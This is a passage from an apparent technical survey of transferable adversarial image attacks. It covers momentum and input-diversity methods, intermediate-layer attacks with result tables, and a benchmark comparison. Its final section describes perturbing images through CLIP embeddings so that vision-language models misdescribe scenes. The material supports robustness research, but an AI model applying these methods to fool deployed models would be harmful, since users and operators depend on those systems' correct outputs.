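$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

Here μ sets how much weight the attack gives to past gradients, and the division puts every gradient on the same scale. Suppose that μ is 1 and that one pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are 3, −1, 3 and −1, in some small unit. Iterative FGSM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 2, 5 and 4, which are all positive, so the pixel moves up every time. Reversals caused by local bends in the source network's loss tend to cancel out, and the direction that remains is more likely to be shared by other networks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, momentum raised the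 attack's success rate on VGG-16 from 36.5 to 57.9 per cent.

The other main way to improve transfer is to compute the gradient on altered copies of the picture. At each step, the input-diversity attack resizes the picture by a random amount, pads it back to its original size and computes the gradient on the result. Patterns that depend on an exact alignment of pixels stop working after resizing, so the attack favours those that don't. This raised success on VGG-16 to 71.0 per cent. Later methods shift, rescale or mix pictures, often averaging the gradient over several copies.

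An attacker can also use several source networks at once. Using momentum to attack four convolutional networks together raised the success rate on Swin, a transformer, from 28.1 to 65.3 per cent.

Researchers have often overstated the gains from new attacks. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that several newer attacks computed gradients on multiple copies of the image per step, while the older attacks they beat used only one. With equal numbers of copies, the early input-diversity attack outperformed all the later ones they tested. They also found that extra iterations can make momentum attacks transfer worse, and that almost all transfer attacks make more visible changes than PGD within the same L-infinity budget.

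### The case for middle layers

Momentum and altered inputs are meant to filter the source network's peculiarities out of an output gradient. An objective defined on an internal layer might avoid some of them from the start. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018) hypothesize in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* that different networks compute similar features up to some depth and then diverge. The final layers turn features into class scores, and each network may do this differently. An attacker should therefore target the deepest layer at which the networks' features are still similar.

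Their layer-by-layer results fit the hypothesis. They ran ten steps of iterative FGSM on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, then ten steps of the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), which pushes a hidden layer's activations further in the direction the first attack moved them. The table gives each network's accuracy afterwards, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The last row shows iterative FGSM run for all 20 steps.

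| Layer attacked | ResNet-18 (source) | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 12.3 | 36.9 | 44.5 |
| First normalisation | 12.6 | 38.5 | 46.0 |
| First block | 15.4 | 43.8 | 51.1 |
| Second block | 12.7 | 35.0 | 43.8 |
| Third block | 7.4 | 27.4 | 36.1 |
| Fourth block | 5.5 | 43.2 | 57.0 |
| Logits | 6.0 | 44.9 | 58.0 |
| None (iterative FGSM) | 3.3 | 45.8 | 58.6 |

Attacks on the source network's third block transferred much better to the other two networks than attacks on any other block. Attacks one block deeper were stronger on the source network but lost nearly all of this improvement in transfer.

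Diverging features may not fully explain that drop. Huang and colleagues later proposed that two effects compete. In deeper layers, the first attack's direction is closer to the direction that fools several networks at once, so following it helps the attack transfer. But the last layers of a network are nearly linear, and an attack there fits the source's boundary, which may be straighter than the boundary most networks share. To test this, they inserted three layers near the end of ResNet-18. Transfer fell less sharply in the late layers when the inserted layers included nonlinear functions, which supports the second effect.

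The size of ILA's advantage depends on which attack it is compared with. The later version of ILA reduced DenseNet-121's accuracy to 27.7 per cent, 18 points lower than iterative FGSM did. Momentum alone reduced it to 35.1 per cent, and ILA built on momentum reached only 30.4. Momentum therefore achieved more than half of the original gain without a hidden-layer goal.

The intermediate level attack (ILA) can strengthen an input-diversity attack by pushing a hidden layer's activations further in the direction that attack has already moved them. On ImageNet, with Inception v3 as the source and a perturbation budget of 0.06, the input-diversity attack alone left Inception v4 with 50.2 per cent accuracy. Adding ILA lowered this to 26.7 per cent.

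### Transferring a chosen class

Making a victim network give one particular wrong answer is much harder than causing any error, and the reported gains from attacking internal states are largest for this task. The table compares a momentum attack on the output with two of the internal attacks described earlier: the Activation Attack, which matches a guide picture's activations, and the feature-distribution attack, which models the chosen class with small classifiers. Each figure is the percentage of pictures that the victim labelled as the chosen class.

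| Internal attack | Images | Source and victim | Budget | Momentum | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 0.07 | 42.5 | 75.1 |
| Activation | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 to ResNet-50 | 0.07 | 37.7 | 55.6 |
| Activation | ImageNet | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 0.07 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Feature distribution, one layer | ImageNet | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 16/255 | 2.2 | 30.9 |
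| Feature distribution, one layer | ImageNet | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 16/255 | 2.9 | 24.3 |
| Feature distribution, five layers plus output loss | ImageNet | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 16/255 | 3.0 | 57.9 |

On ImageNet, the Activation Attack made ResNet-50 misclassify 80.6 per cent of pictures, compared with 47.8 per cent for the momentum attack, but it hardly ever produced the chosen class. Inkawhich and colleagues found that no layer they examined in the ImageNet source network separated the classes well, so moving towards one guide picture didn't reliably mean moving towards its class. Modelling the whole class with a small classifier largely solved this problem.

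In Inkawhich and colleagues' multi-layer tests from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the best result came from attacking the output as well as hidden layers. Attacking one hidden layer gave 19.4 per cent, and attacking five gave 38.6 per cent. Attacking one hidden layer and the output, using the ordinary targeted loss, gave 40.3 per cent, so adding the output helped about as much as adding four more hidden layers.

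The best layer to attack depended on the source network and the dataset. For the Activation Attack on CIFAR-10, it was deep in DenseNet-121 and in the middle of VGG-19. On ImageNet, early and middle layers of DenseNet-121 worked best. Changing the victim network hardly altered the pattern, so an attacker can choose a layer by testing transfer between two networks of their own. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that targeted success peaks at the layer where features change from suiting the task to suiting the particular network. Their main evidence for this explanation is the peak itself, so the peak can't also independently confirm it.

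All the attacks in the table took ten steps, which may be too few for a fair comparison. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) found that earlier tests had overstated the difficulty of targeted transfer by stopping after a few iterations, according to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023). With enough steps, even iterative FGSM combined with simple transfer methods did well. Raising the target's logit directly, instead of lowering the cross-entropy, helped further. The logit's gradient doesn't fade as the source network becomes confident in the target class, so later steps probably still help.

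*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that, for one pair of networks, the logit attack's targeted success rose from 31.4 per cent after 20 steps to 64.0 after 100 and 71.8 after 300. This attack also used momentum, input diversity and shifted copies. The momentum attacks in the table ran for only ten steps and did not alter the inputs, so the table exaggerates the advantage of attacking internal states over the best output attacks.

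### Families under one protocol

The table gives untargeted success rates from Wang and colleagues' benchmark for examples made on ResNet-50, averaged over three other convolutional networks and four transformers. MEF searches for flat maxima, where the loss stays high if the picture changes slightly. DRA retrains the source network before attacking it, and OPS combines many transformations with random changes. BFA and P2FA weight hidden features by their importance. BFA is also designed to suppress features specific to the source network and strengthen those that other networks share.

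| Attack | Goal | ResNet-50 (source) | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | output | 49.2 | 45.2 | 16.0 |
| Iterative FGSM | output | 99.6 | 29.3 | 12.3 |
| Momentum | output | 99.9 | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| Input diversity | output | 98.7 | 64.8 | 40.5 |
| ILA | hidden layer | 98.7 | 55.6 | 25.1 |
| P2FA | hidden layer | 100.0 | 93.2 | 69.5 |
| BFA | hidden layer | 98.4 | 90.4 | 73.5 |
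| MEF | output | 99.3 | 93.6 | 81.6 |
| DRA | output | 94.3 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| OPS | output | 99.8 | 98.7 | 94.8 |

The best hidden-layer attacks do far better than momentum and input diversity, but worse than the best attacks that keep an output goal. They fall further behind those attacks on transformers, whose design differs most from the source network's. If middle layers are useful because networks share them, one would hope to see the benefit on transformers. ILA does slightly better than momentum on these seven networks and slightly worse against the benchmark's five defences.

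Wang and colleagues warn against ranking different families of attacks directly, because an attacker can combine them. The attacks ran for the same number of steps but used different amounts of computation, since many recent ones compute gradients on several altered copies of the input at every step. A fairer test would use the same transformations and the same number of gradients for output and hidden-layer goals. The benchmark doesn't test such combinations, so OPS's lead is stronger evidence that varied inputs help than that hidden-layer goals are weak.

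Its targeted results are also mixed. With 300 steps, L2T, which learns combinations of input transformations, succeeded on an average of 56.6 per cent of pictures across all 13 networks and defences, including the source. CFM, which mixes activations from clean pictures into the source's layers, averaged 37.7 per cent. The plain logit attack averaged 14.8 per cent, and FFT, which adjusts a middle layer towards the target class, averaged 13.3 per cent.

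Wang and colleagues conclude that attacking intermediate representations consistently works better than attacking the logits. FFT's result contradicts this, and CFM supports it only in part, because mixing activations changes how the source network processes a picture but doesn't by itself define an objective for the activations. The logit attack may also have been unusually weak in this test, since it succeeded on only 57.2 per cent of pictures on the source network itself, while L2T succeeded on all of them. The benchmark includes neither the Activation Attack nor the feature-distribution attacks, so their large gains have not yet been compared with those of a strong output attack under the same conditions.

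### Image encoders and wrong descriptions

Attacks on internal states can also carry over to models that describe pictures. CLIP is a widely used pair of encoders trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. An attacker can alter a picture until its CLIP embedding resembles that of a different picture, then show it to a model whose own encoder the attacker can't access. If the two encoders represent pictures in similar ways, the model may describe the wrong scene.

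Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer of attacks between vision-language models to the shared space that vision-language training creates. They cite VLATTACK, which alters the image and text together and fools models it wasn't computed on. They also note that attacks often transfer poorly when they take too little account of how a model combines images and text.

Rajaram and colleagues found that an attack on a vision-language model's output can fail when the prompt changes. An attack on the image embedding has an advantage when the image encoder doesn't receive the prompt, because the altered embedding then stays the same whatever the user asks.
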